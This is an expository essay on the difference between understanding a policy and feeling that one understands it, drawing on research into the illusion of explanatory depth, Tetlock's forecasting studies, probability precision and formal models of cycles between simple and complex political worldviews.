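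## Understanding a policy and feeling that one understands it

Philosophers often describe understanding as a grasp of how the parts of something depend on one another. Someone who understands a policy in this sense can predict what it will do, explain why, and handle new cases. A simplification improves understanding if it makes people better at these things, and degrades understanding if it makes them worse.

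Suppose two residents both know that vouchers bring no average gain in the New York model, but only one also remembers that the taxes that fund them drive some households away. When asked what would happen if nobody could leave the area, this resident can work out that the vouchers might then bring a gain, as they do in the model. The resident who has only memorised the result cannot work this out.

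Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that people care about this difference because it helps them decide whom to trust and whom to learn from. Two people with the same record of right answers may do very differently on an unfamiliar problem. Asking them for an explanation, or posing a "what if" question, is a quicker way to tell them apart than waiting for a longer record. Their mistakes are informative too. The second resident might consistently overestimate how many people leave when a tax rises, while the first resident's errors would be erratic.

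### Is understanding a kind of compression?

The astronomer Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. Examples like this have led some people to think that understanding is compression, or describing a lot of data briefly. Daniel Wilkenfeld defended this view in *Understanding as Compression* (2018). As Queloz and Beckmann summarise it, people understand something to the extent that they can produce useful information about it from a shorter description.

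Suppose a resident keeps a list of 100 past housing measures and writes 1 next to each if market rents rose afterwards and 0 if they didn't. Instead of writing all 100 digits, the resident could write down a rule, such as "rents rise after government intervention and not otherwise", and list the exceptions. Suppose the rule and the number of exceptions take 20 digits. Each exception takes 7 more, because seven zeros and ones are enough to number 100 measures. A finer rule that separates rent caps from vouchers might take 34 digits but leave fewer exceptions.

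| Method | Digits for the rule | Exceptions | Digits for the results or exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | – | 100 | 100 |
| Coarse rule | 20 | 10 | 70 | 90 |
| Finer rule | 34 | 3 | 21 | 55 |

The finer rule is longer, but it compresses the list more. With 12 exceptions instead of 10, the coarse rule would take 104 digits and save nothing. On this view, a rule can be too simple as well as too complicated.

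Queloz and Beckmann give an example from logic of how a smaller vocabulary can make statements longer. Logicians can replace "and", "or" and "not" with a single symbol that means "not both", but they need three of these symbols to write "A or B". Similarly, a resident whose only word for housing policy is "intervention" has less to remember, but needs a whole phrase each time to distinguish vouchers from rent caps.

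Queloz and Beckmann reject Wilkenfeld's view that understanding is the same as compression. A stenographer could copy Brahe's observations in shorthand and fit them into a much shorter book without learning anything about the planets. A city clerk who writes "RS" for "rent-stabilised" also shortens the housing records without learning anything about rents. Kepler used a pattern in how planets move, while the stenographer and the clerk use patterns in how people write. For Queloz and Beckmann, understanding a subject means having a mental model that captures how its parts depend on one another. Such a model makes events more predictable, and people don't need to store separately what they can predict, so compression is a by-product of understanding.

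Even a rule about rents, rather than words, may not be enough for understanding. If councils mostly adopt rent caps when rents are already climbing, the rule "rents rise after a cap" would shorten the resident's list, but a council couldn't use it to work out what a cap would do, just as a doctor can't work out what a drug would do from total cholesterol. Queloz and Beckmann can accept this, since they count answering "what if" questions as a sign of understanding, but their definition doesn't mention causes.

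### Understanding that people can show and teach

Limited memory explains why people can't use enormous mental models, but not why they admire an account that fits into a few principles. Queloz and Beckmann think the reason is partly social. Experts have to show quickly that they deserve trust, and teachers have limited time to pass on what they know. A few general principles make both tasks easier.

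Their formula allows for this by giving extra weight to the length of the rule. In the housing example, the finer rule is better if a digit of the rule has less than 3.5 times the weight of a digit of the exceptions. An official who works alone might weight both equally and use the finer rule. A councillor who has to explain the rule at dozens of public meetings might give its length a weight of 5. The coarse rule then has the lower score, 170 against 191, so the councillor should use it.

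Without such social pressure, people may end up with what Queloz and Beckmann call "opaque" understanding, in which a model predicts accurately but is too complicated for anyone to explain. Their example is large climate models. In fields where little is predictable, such as history, they expect "schematic" understanding, simple patterns that predict only a little. Much of what people understand about rare events, such as national pension reforms, is probably schematic.

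This philosophical argument about why people value simple accounts needs historical or experimental evidence to support it. The social pressure could also favour bad models, because a false rule that fits into one sentence is as easy to teach as a true one. Residents at a public meeting can tell at once how clearly a councillor explains a policy, but may wait years to find out whether the councillor was right.

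### Can a falsehood be part of understanding?

Simple accounts often contain claims that are strictly false. The philosopher Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), argues that such claims, which she calls "felicitous falsehoods", can be part of understanding. Physicists, for example, use a model of a gas in which the molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. No real gas is like this, but the model helps people see how pressure, volume and temperature are related.

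The New York model also contains a falsehood. Favilukis and colleagues leave out economy-wide risk, as if the city never went through a national boom or slump. A resident can still use the model to learn how taxes affect migration, but the omission would be a serious problem for someone who wanted to know how vouchers work in a recession. The claim that "all government intervention affects rents in the same way" is also false, and it hides the differences between interventions that a tenant in Manhattan needs to know about.

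Other philosophers reply that a falsehood is only a tool, and that understanding consists of the true beliefs it helps people reach, such as the belief that a local tax can make people move. This disagreement matters little to someone choosing between simplifications, because on either view the resident has to take the falsehood into account, as Lippmann said of fictions.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

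People can feel that they understand something even if they can't explain it or predict what it will do. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth. People with this illusion believe they understand how something works better than they can actually explain it.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding and then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

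One likely cause is that people confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that the question "How does this work?" can mean either. Someone who asks it about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves carry sound. Similarly, a resident who knows that vouchers help poor tenants pay their rent may feel they know how vouchers work without ever having thought about where the money comes from. Another cause may be that people feel they already know what they could easily look up, as *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests.

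Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and Jeffrey Zemla (2010) traced the illusion of understanding to thinking abstractly when the question is about details. *Do you really know why you hate the incumbent?*, by the psychologist Markman (2010), describes how they asked Democrats and Republicans to rate their understanding of the 2008 presidential primary candidates' positions on issues such as immigration, health care and taxes. Most people thought they were fairly knowledgeable, but rated themselves much lower after trying to describe a position.

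Before people gave their ratings, the researchers also asked some of them to describe why they do everyday jobs such as washing the dishes, which encourages abstract thought, and others to describe how they do them, which encourages concrete thought. The "why" group was far too confident in its ability to explain the candidates' positions, while the "how" group showed no strong illusion of understanding.

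Thinking in broad categories may therefore keep people from noticing gaps in their knowledge as well as differences between policies. Someone who thinks of a rent cap only as "government intervention" has little reason to notice that they can't say how landlords would respond. But most of Alter and colleagues' studies were about household objects, and describing a candidate's position is different from explaining how a policy works.

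### Does explaining a policy moderate opinions?

In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested whether people overestimate how well they understand policies and whether this illusion supports extreme views. In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, including a flat income tax and a trading system for carbon emissions. After they explained, step by step, how two of the policies work, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a 7-point scale.

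Their opinions also became slightly more moderate. Among people who gave their opinion both before and after explaining, the average distance from the middle of the scale, which could range from 0 to 3, fell from 1.41 to 1.28. These people might have felt obliged to sound less certain after giving a poor explanation, so a second group gave their opinions only after explaining, and their average was 1.19.

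The second experiment compared explaining how a policy works with listing reasons for supporting or opposing it. As in the first experiment, people who explained a policy felt they understood it less well afterwards, and their opinions became more moderate. Listing reasons only slightly reduced how well people felt they understood the policy and left their opinions as extreme as before. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people can find reasons in values, hearsay or general principles without knowing much about the policy.

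In the third experiment, people could keep a 20-cent bonus, turn it down, or donate it to a group that campaigned for or against the policy. Among those with the most extreme opinions, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

These findings suggested an easy remedy for political extremism, but the samples were small. The second experiment's final sample had only 112 people. Those who explained a policy moderated their views more than those who listed reasons, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

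Larger studies have not found the moderating effect. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. People again felt they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before.

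Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong after the city's political conflict, using more controversial issues. Opinions were more extreme when people explained the policies, the opposite of the original result. Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo, in *I Know That I Know Nothing*, tested the related idea that people who discover how little they understand will be less prejudiced against those who disagree with them. Their first experiment, with 296 people, did not support it.

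The effect may depend on the issue. Steven Sloman, who worked on the original study, and Marc-Lluís Vives suggest in *Is political extremism supported by an illusion of understanding?* (2022) that explaining can moderate opinions about policies that people judge by their consequences, but not opinions that rest on sacred values. Someone who supports carbon trading only because it should reduce emissions has a reason to hesitate after failing to explain how it would do so, while someone who opposes a policy because they think it violates rights does not. This might help explain the Hong Kong result, but it is a less convincing explanation of Crawford and Ruscio's, because they followed the original experiments closely.

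Another, simpler reason to doubt that opinions should become more moderate is that voters may rely on an expert or a party they have good reason to trust. Similarly, a patient who can't explain how an antibiotic works may still be right to take it on a doctor's advice. Learning that they can't explain a policy should lower voters' confidence only if that confidence depended on their own understanding.

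### What a drop in felt understanding means

The finding that people feel they understand a policy less after trying to explain it has held up much better than the finding that their opinions change. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* (Humiston, 2023) also found this drop in a much larger sample than earlier studies had used. But the drop may not come from people discovering gaps in their knowledge of the particular policy they explain.

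Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked people to rate their understanding of six things, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. A control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. One experiment used only mechanical devices, and another also included snow, earthquakes, trade with China and legal immigration. The table shows the average change in ratings on a 7-point scale.

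| What people did between the ratings | Devices only | Devices, nature and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the thing they were rating | −0.36 | −0.21 |
| Explained something else | −0.44 | −0.42 |
| Copied out a text | −0.19 | −0.15 |

Some of the fall in people's ratings of their own understanding came from rating themselves a second time, since even people who explained nothing gave lower ratings. People who explained something lowered their ratings further, including for things unrelated to what they had explained. For example, failing to explain how a zip works could make someone less sure that they understood immigration.

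Meyers and colleagues think people may generalise from one failure to the rest of their knowledge, or may have been overconfident about everything to begin with. In either case, a resident who tries to explain a rent cap may learn that they understand less than they thought, but not what they are missing. They could lower their rating of their own understanding from 5 to 4 without thinking about how landlords will respond. To find that gap, they would need to compare their explanation with a better one or test a prediction.

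### Clarity as a reason to stop thinking

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that a feeling of understanding can be dangerous. He points out that people with limited time need some way to decide when they have thought about a question for long enough, and that a sense of clarity is a convenient sign. When a subject feels clear, people tend to stop investigating it.

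Taking a feeling of clarity as a sign of understanding is often sensible, because real understanding tends to make things feel clear. But other people can produce the feeling without the understanding. Nguyen describes how a system of ideas could do this by imitating the experience of real understanding. It would make explanations easy to produce, connect many facts, and be easy to apply and share. Someone who adopted it would feel that everything made sense, and would have little reason to look for its mistakes.

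Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which can explain almost any event as the work of the same hidden group, and the use of simple numbers by large institutions. A city could, for instance, give every housing policy an "affordability score" from 1 to 100. Residents could see that a rent cap scored 71 and a voucher scheme 64, and feel that they had settled the question. They might never ask whether the score included rents in uncontrolled homes or the taxes that pay for the vouchers.

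Nguyen's argument also implies a problem with using explanations to decide whom to trust. Queloz and Beckmann list short, principled explanations among the signs of understanding, but these are some of the easiest signs to fake. Correct predictions about new cases are harder to fake.

A sense of clarity may not be what keeps people from changing their minds. If it were, weakening it should make them more open to new arguments. Humiston tested a version of this idea, expecting a persuasive argument about a policy to have more effect on people who had first tried to explain the policy. Instead, these people changed their positions less than people who hadn't tried to explain it.

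Meyers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that gives Nguyen some support. After failing to explain something, people moved their opinions on economic issues further towards a consensus when it was attributed to economists than when the same consensus was attributed to the public. Losing the feeling of understanding may therefore make people more willing to rely on experts without making them easier to persuade in general.

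Neither result is enough to confirm or reject Nguyen's claim, which is about when people stop investigating, not how much an argument changes their views. A more direct test would give people equally accurate accounts of a policy, make some feel clearer than others, and record how much more each person chose to read.

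## Whether finer distinctions make better political judgement

Correct predictions are harder to fake than clear explanations, so they are a good test of whether people who draw more distinctions understand politics better. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In its first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he says political arguments stall because each side insists on scoring its own performance. For example, when no weapons of mass destruction turned up after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, some people who had predicted them said the weapons would still appear, and others said it had been prudent to overestimate the threat.

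### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Most had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years of experience. A typical question had three possible outcomes. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* gives the example of whether a country's growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The expert rated the chance of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Tschoegl and Armstrong's (2007) *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* reports that Tetlock had 82,361 forecasts by 2003. Other accounts give about 28,000, probably because they count each set of three ratings as one prediction.

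Tetlock scored the forecasts in two ways. Calibration measures whether events happen as often as the expert predicts. For a well-calibrated expert, about 10% of the events rated at 10% occur. Discrimination measures how well the expert gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Someone who always gives each of the three outcomes a one-third probability is perfectly calibrated, because one of them always happens, but has no discrimination.

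On average, the experts did barely better than that. A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book, reports that about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not. The experts were more accurate than a group of Berkeley undergraduates but hardly, if at all, more accurate than well-informed non-experts. Experience and political ideology made no significant difference to accuracy.

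The experts' style of thinking did affect their scores. Tetlock borrowed the names "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things and combine ideas from different sources. The table shows some of the book's scores, as reported in Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. Higher is better, and the average expert scores zero.

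| Source of the forecasts | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| A rule that cautiously extends the recent trend in each case | 0.035 |
| Statistical models | 0.070 |

The best foxes' predictions explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the statistical models explained 47% on average. These models estimate how an outcome such as growth depends on its own past values and on those of a few related variables. They therefore leave out most of what an expert knows about a country, but give precise weights to the information they include.

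Hedgehogs were also more confident, which could explain some of their poor results. A hedgehog and a fox might always agree on which of three outcomes is likeliest, and be right half the time. The hedgehog gives that outcome 90% and the other two 5% each, while the fox gives it 60% and the others 20% each. A common scoring method adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. The hedgehog averages 0.865, which is worse than the 0.667 someone would get by giving every outcome a one-in-three chance, while the fox averages 0.64 with the same picks as the hedgehog.

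But foxes did better on discrimination as well as calibration, so caution can't be the whole explanation. They also learned more from surprises. Collins reports that foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%. If the rule required a drop in confidence from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would drop to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%.

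Foxes predicted better in their own fields than outside them, but hedgehogs predicted worse in theirs. Detailed knowledge apparently helps people who can consider it from several angles, but may give people with one big idea more material to fit into that idea. However, Tetlock did not assign anyone a style of thinking, so foxes and hedgehogs may have differed in other ways. A fox can use broad categories. The resident who asks three simple questions about each housing measure is thinking like a fox, although each question sorts the measures into only two groups.

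### When more possibilities make forecasts worse

Tetlock also tried to make experts more open-minded by having them consider a range of scenarios before forecasting. Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that didn't fit their theories and were as accurate as before, while foxes took the scenarios seriously and became less accurate.

Experts can give too much weight to unlikely possibilities when they consider each one separately. For example, an expert might think a government has a 20% chance of falling within a year. Asked about particular ways it could fall, the expert might give a 10% chance to a coup, 15% to a lost election and 10% to a resignation. Each figure seems reasonable, but together they imply a 35% chance. Tschoegl and Armstrong note that Tetlock could get more foxes, who draw on many ideas, than hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, to give probabilities that added up to more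 than 100%. Drawing finer distinctions therefore helps only if people check that the parts are consistent with the whole.

Tschoegl and Armstrong also defend hedgehogs. People who use forecasts need to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. If four foxes predict growth of 1.8%, 2%, 2.1% and 2.1%, and two hedgehogs predict −1% and 5%, the average is 2% with or without the hedgehogs. But the hedgehogs draw attention to a possible recession and a possible boom that the foxes' forecasts leave out. This works only if the hedgehogs disagree with one another, and they may not if a government hires its advisers from one school of thought.

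Expertise may be useful even when experts forecast poorly. Bueno de Mesquita (2010) argues that what makes someone an expert is unusual knowledge of a subject, not a reliable way of turning facts into predictions. Local knowledge can also be crucial in a particular case. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), Tetlock said regional experts had been the most accurate about the Iraq War.

His study is also only indirect evidence about policy, since most of his questions were about what would happen, rather than what a policy would cause. Nobody can check a prediction about a policy's effect just by waiting, because we see what happens either with the policy or without it, but not both.

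### Can people learn to forecast better?

Tetlock's experts were anonymous and had nothing to win, so they may not have done their best. In 2011, an American intelligence research agency began a tournament in which five research programmes competed to make the most accurate forecasts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that their programme, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best methods for combining forecasts did 60% better than a simple average of the forecasts of untrained people working alone.

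The project randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions, which makes it better evidence about causes than the earlier study. Training in avoiding common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did working in teams or betting in prediction markets. Each year the project put the most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average the following year, as it would have if they had just been lucky. Tetlock and colleagues also found that forecasters underreacted to news more often than they overreacted.

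### How precise should a probability be?

In 1961, President Kennedy asked his military chiefs about a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but wrote in their report to him that it had "a fair chance". The report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) use this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to introduce the question of how precisely intelligence reports should state probabilities. Many analysts avoid numbers because they think politics is too complex for precise probabilities to mean anything.

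Friedman and colleagues tested whether finer distinctions make political forecasts more accurate, using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. In that project, 1,832 people answered 380 questions between 2011 and 2015, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers grouped the forecasters' percentages into broader ranges that matched the language of intelligence reports, and measured how much less accurate the forecasts became.

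Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Dividing that scale into *k* equal ranges and rounding each probability to the middle of its range raises the average squared error by 1/(2*k*²) of its original value.

| Number of ranges | Language that corresponds to it | Expected rise in error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "We judge that…" | 12.5% |
| 3 | Low, moderate or high confidence | 5.6% |
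| 7 | Phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain" | 1.0% |
| 101 | Whole percentages | Under 0.01% |

Real forecasters aren't perfectly calibrated, and rounding can help the overconfident ones. If a forecaster gives a 99% chance to events that happen 85% of the time, rounding the forecast to the middle of the top seventh of the probability scale, about 93%, reduces the error from 0.147 to 0.134. If most forecasters were this overconfident, vaguer language would make their forecasts more accurate.

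Friedman and colleagues found that expressing forecasts in broader ranges consistently made them less accurate, even with the seven ranges that American intelligence agencies recommend. The result didn't depend on how they scored the forecasts, how far ahead people were predicting, or whether the probabilities were extreme. A wide variety of people could make useful distinctions between percentages, and education and numerical skill mattered less than one might expect.

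Rounding did the most damage to good forecasts. The psychologist Barbara Mellers said in an email about the research to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which works to prevent atrocities, that broad categories discard the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters. This makes sense because good forecasters can confidently tell when an event is unlikely. If a calibrated forecaster gives an event a 2% chance, rounding to the middle of the lowest of seven equal categories, about 7%, raises the expected error by 13%. If a calibrated but less informed forecaster gives it a 30% chance, rounding to the middle of the matching category raises the expected error by 1.6%.

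Jakobsen's proof that finer beliefs don't always improve decisions still holds, but the forecasting results undermine the claim that precise political probabilities are meaningless.

### Exact figures and what they mean

Fuzzy-trace theory, by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, seems to support the opposite approach. According to the theory, people remember both the exact wording or numbers and the gist, or basic meaning. People prefer to decide by the gist, and experts rely on it more than novices do.

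In a well-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between a treatment that will save 200 of them and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most choose the first. When researchers describe the same treatments by how many people will die, most choose the gamble. Reyna proposes that people simplify the first version to a choice between saving some and perhaps saving none, and the second to a choice between some dying and perhaps none dying. The effect weakens if researchers leave out the words about saving nobody, as her theory predicts.

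Relying on the gist of a problem can make people inconsistent. In a 2014 experiment, Reyna and colleagues found that changes in wording affected intelligence agents more than college students. The agents' experience may have taught them to look for the meaning of a problem, but here it led them to give different answers to the same question.

An intelligence dispute before the Iraq War shows how details can also mislead. In 2001, American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 strong aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. In the CIA's tests, the tubes failed at 96,000 to 100,100 revolutions per minute, while a centrifuge would run at about 90,000. Those figures made the tubes look strong enough, but they didn't prove that the tubes could keep running at 90,000. An expert quoted in a 2004 Senate report said that, similarly, running a car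 engine briefly at 6,500 revolutions per minute doesn't prove that it could do so all the way across the country.

The comparison with a car is much simpler than the test results, but it keeps the important distinction between running for a moment and running continuously. A non-expert might not have known which detail to keep. Similarly, Ms. Lodge could manage with two concepts in her search for a house if they were the right ones.

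A simple message can also persuade people when it is wrong. Experts at the Department of Energy thought using the tubes in centrifuges was "credible but unlikely" and that rockets were a more likely use. The CIA said the tubes were probably for centrifuges, and analysts at another agency found the CIA's presentation very compelling. One case can't show how often this happens, but here a vague, confident conclusion may have prevailed over a more careful one.

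The forecasting research and fuzzy-trace theory are mostly compatible, because they are about different stages of a decision. Analysts can make fine distinctions when estimating a probability, then explain in simple terms what it means. Kennedy's advisers could have written, "This will probably fail. We put its chance of success at 30%." The first sentence would have prevented the misunderstanding, and Kennedy could have used the estimate to decide whether the risk was worth taking.

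Giving only the gist or only the number is risky. When readers have different goals, a gist such as "unlikely to succeed" might put off a government that would gladly accept a 30% chance. How serious a number is also depends on the context, since a 5% risk might be alarmingly high for a vaccine but low for an operation that could save a patient's life.

### Predicting people whose ideas differ

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman (not the forecasting researcher of the same name) argues in *Power Without Knowledge* (2019) that policy experts also oversimplify. Gunn (2020) summarises his argument in *Political Epistemology Beyond Democratic Theory*. To solve a social problem, a government has to know how widespread it is, what causes it, what would reduce it, and what the solution would cost and what unintended effects it would have. This usually requires predicting how people will respond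 to a policy.

How people respond to a policy depends on how they interpret it, which depends on everything else they believe. One landlord may keep all their flats after a rent cap because they expect the next council to repeal it, while another may sell immediately because they expect stricter rules. An economist who thinks of both as "landlords facing a lower return" will expect them to do the same thing. Friedman calls these differences in people's beliefs ideational heterogeneity.

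Lerner argues in *Social Science and the Problem of Interpretation* that such differences aren't random, so larger samples won't necessarily average them out. This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because a pollster who interviews a random sample of landlords can estimate how many plan to sell without knowing where their beliefs came from. The greater difficulty is that landlords may change their plans once the cap takes effect and they see what others do.

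Friedman also thinks that knowledge can make experts more dogmatic. He builds on Lippmann's idea that stereotypes shape what people notice. The more experts learn, the more evidence they seem to have for what they already think, which Friedman calls a "spiral of conviction". This could explain why Tetlock's hedgehogs did worse in their own fields. It could also explain why some studies find that well-informed people are more biased, even if they aren't trying to protect a belief or please their friends.

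Several critics question how much the variety of people's ideas matters. Gunn reports that Zeynep Pamuk wants evidence of how much difficulty this variety causes. Without such evidence, nobody can say whether it is a bigger obstacle than missing data, poor measurement or researchers' own biases. Julian Reiss accepts that it is a serious problem but thinks social scientists can still get better at predicting behaviour. He expects experts to keep disagreeing for other reasons too, including their different visions of a good society.

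Friedman says the size of the problem varies from case to case, and he doesn't claim to know how large it is. People who grow up with the same schools, news and social norms may interpret a policy in much the same way. Lerner thinks the problem may be even worse than Friedman says, because people differ in what their experiences feel like as well as in what they think. For example, someone can know why a government office has long queues without knowing what it is like to stand in one.

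Tetlock's results don't settle the dispute. Most experts forecast badly, which could be because varied ideas make people unpredictable, but also because the experts were overconfident or lacked data. The statistical models did much better without any information about what people were thinking, so some collective behaviour must be fairly regular. But these models mostly extend past patterns, and a new policy may break those patterns by giving people something new to interpret. The tournament shows that forecasts can improve, as Reiss hopes, but not that they can improve enough to guide a major reform.

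Friedman proposes relying less on such predictions by making it easier for people to leave situations they dislike. A tenant usually knows whether their flat is damp better than an official knows how to improve thousands of flats. Housing vouchers fit this idea because tenants can use them to move. But Robert Reamer and Jonathan Benson object that a government would still have to predict the effects of the taxes and rules that make leaving possible. The tax-driven migration in the New York model illustrates their point. Friedman accepts that his system would need some predictions and claims only that it would need fewer.

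### If the answer is obvious, why hasn't anyone done it?

Friedman thinks ordinary citizens oversimplify in a different way. He argues that many of them assume social problems have obvious solutions. If the solutions are obvious, the government must be failing to solve these problems because it lacks the will rather than the knowledge. People who assume this will also tend to think that anyone who opposes their solution wants the problem to continue.

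In *The Simplicity Assumption*, the economist Kling describes an acquaintance who told him, after Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, that helicopters were the obvious way to deliver supplies. The acquaintance concluded that the relief agency was incompetent and that President Trump didn't care about the victims. Kling looked up the island's population, over three million, and compared it with what a helicopter can carry. The relief effort may still have been poor, but the lack of helicopters was weak evidence of anyone's motives.

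A failure is weaker evidence of bad motives when the task was hard. Suppose 20% of officials have bad intentions, and 90% of their projects fail. Someone who believes that well-meaning officials always succeed will take any failure as proof of bad intentions. But if 60% of well-meaning officials' projects fail too, a failure raises the chance of bad intentions only from 20% to about 27%.

Friedman supports his account with American surveys and focus groups. The account also fits Elmendorf and colleagues' finding that people blame developers and landlords for high housing prices. But people can also blame someone's motives because they dislike that person's party or have evidence of corruption. A better test would be to persuade randomly chosen people that a problem is difficult and see whether they become more charitable towards those who failed to solve it.

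Politicians may also know that a problem is complicated and still talk as if it were simple. One reader of an Econlib post about Friedman's book had advised developing countries on economic policy. The reader said that few officials disagreed with the advice once they had discussed it, but nothing happened. The reader thought incentives explained this better than naivety, because politicians need tangible plans they can explain to voters and carry out before the next election.

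## Why simple accounts of policy keep winning support

Politicians have an incentive to offer plans that voters can easily follow. Two mathematical models show how simple accounts of policy could keep returning to power even when they work badly, and even among voters who all want the same thing and learn from experience.

### Giving one policy all the credit

Levy, Razin and Young (2022), in *Misspecified Politics and the Recurrence of Populism*, imagine two groups of voters who both want less crime. In their model, policing and social programmes, such as youth services, can both reduce crime. The "complex" group understands this, while the "simple" group thinks only policing works.

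Suppose one unit of either policing or social programmes cuts crime by 1 point, and the cost of each rises with the square of its size. The budget for one unit of policing could instead pay for about 0.71 units of each. Spending it all on policing cuts crime by 1 point, while splitting it evenly cuts crime by about 1.41 points.

While the complex group governs, the simple group sees 0.71 units of policing and a 1.41-point fall in crime. Because it gives the social programmes no credit, it eventually concludes that one unit of policing would cut crime by 2 points and that the government is wasting half its budget. Statisticians call this mistake omitted variable bias. When the simple group governs, it spends the whole budget on policing, and the poor results bring its estimate back down towards 1 point. The table shows what each group would come to expect if one of them stayed in office indefinitely.

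| Group in office | Actual fall in crime | Fall the simple group expects from its own policy | Fall the complex group expects from its own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Simple | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

Neither group can stay in office indefinitely. The groups are the same size, and people vote only if they think the result matters enough to be worth the effort. In the model, the group that expects more from its own policy has more to lose, so more of its members vote and it wins. The simple group therefore takes office when its estimate rises above 1.41 points and loses it when the estimate falls below that.

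In the long run, the simple group's estimate stays close to 1.41 points, 41% too high, and the group governs about 41% of the time. If it overlooked more policies, it would exaggerate more but govern less often. For example, with four equally effective policies, a group that recognised only one would come to think that policy was twice as effective as it is, and would govern a third of the time.

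Bad luck hastens a change of government because a bad year reduces the governing group's confidence more than its opponents'. In simulations by Levy and colleagues, about half the changes of government coincided with bad luck when luck had little effect on crime, and almost all did when luck had a large effect.

The simple group doesn't need to know why its opponents fund social programmes. It may assume they are corrupt, much as Kling's acquaintance took the lack of helicopters to mean that officials didn't care. Levy and colleagues connect this to populism, which sets ordinary people against an elite.

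The cycle depends on the simple group never reconsidering which policies matter, and on everyone knowing the level of crime there would be without any policy. If the simple group also had to estimate that level, it could explain its opponents' success by assuming that crime would have been low anyway. The cycle would then stop, unless the size of the budget varied from year to year.

Levy and colleagues point to American data on prison numbers and public support for being tough on crime. Support and the growth in imprisonment both declined from 1950 to 1970, rose until the mid-1990s and then declined until 2010. The pattern resembles a cycle, but the data cover only one rise and fall and don't show that people came to favour tougher policing because a mixed policy had worked.

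### When voters can't follow the argument

In the second model, from Jehiel and Moisson's *Political Cycles over Worldviews* (2026), politicians compete by offering worldviews. A worldview sorts all combinations of situation and policy into categories and gives each category a predicted success rate. For example, if a disease outbreak can be mild or severe and the government can vaccinate people or do nothing, there are four combinations, which a worldview can group into one to four categories.

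Voters can assess a worldview only if it has no more categories than they can handle. The limit could come from a small working memory, a lack of time or energy, or poor news coverage. Of the worldviews they can assess, voters choose the one that best fits the record of past results. If they can't assess any, they abstain.

In each election, an incumbent who must keep their previous worldview faces a challenger who can choose any worldview and wants the largest possible share of the votes cast. The record is so long that every candidate already offers the best worldview for the number of categories they use, so a challenger can offer a better fit only by adding categories.

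Suppose 30% of voters can handle only one category, 25% up to two, 23% up to three and 22% up to four. Suppose also that more categories always fit the record better.

| Incumbent's categories | Challenger's categories | Vote for challenger | Vote for incumbent | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| 3 | 4 | 22% | 23% | 55% |
| 3 | 1 | 55% | 45% | 0% |

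A challenger with two categories beats an incumbent with one, because everyone who can assess both prefers the better fit. A challenger with three categories then beats the incumbent with two, although 30% of voters can't follow either of them. In the next election, a challenger with four categories would narrowly lose, but one with a single category wins the support of the 55% who can't follow the three-category incumbent, and the cycle starts again.

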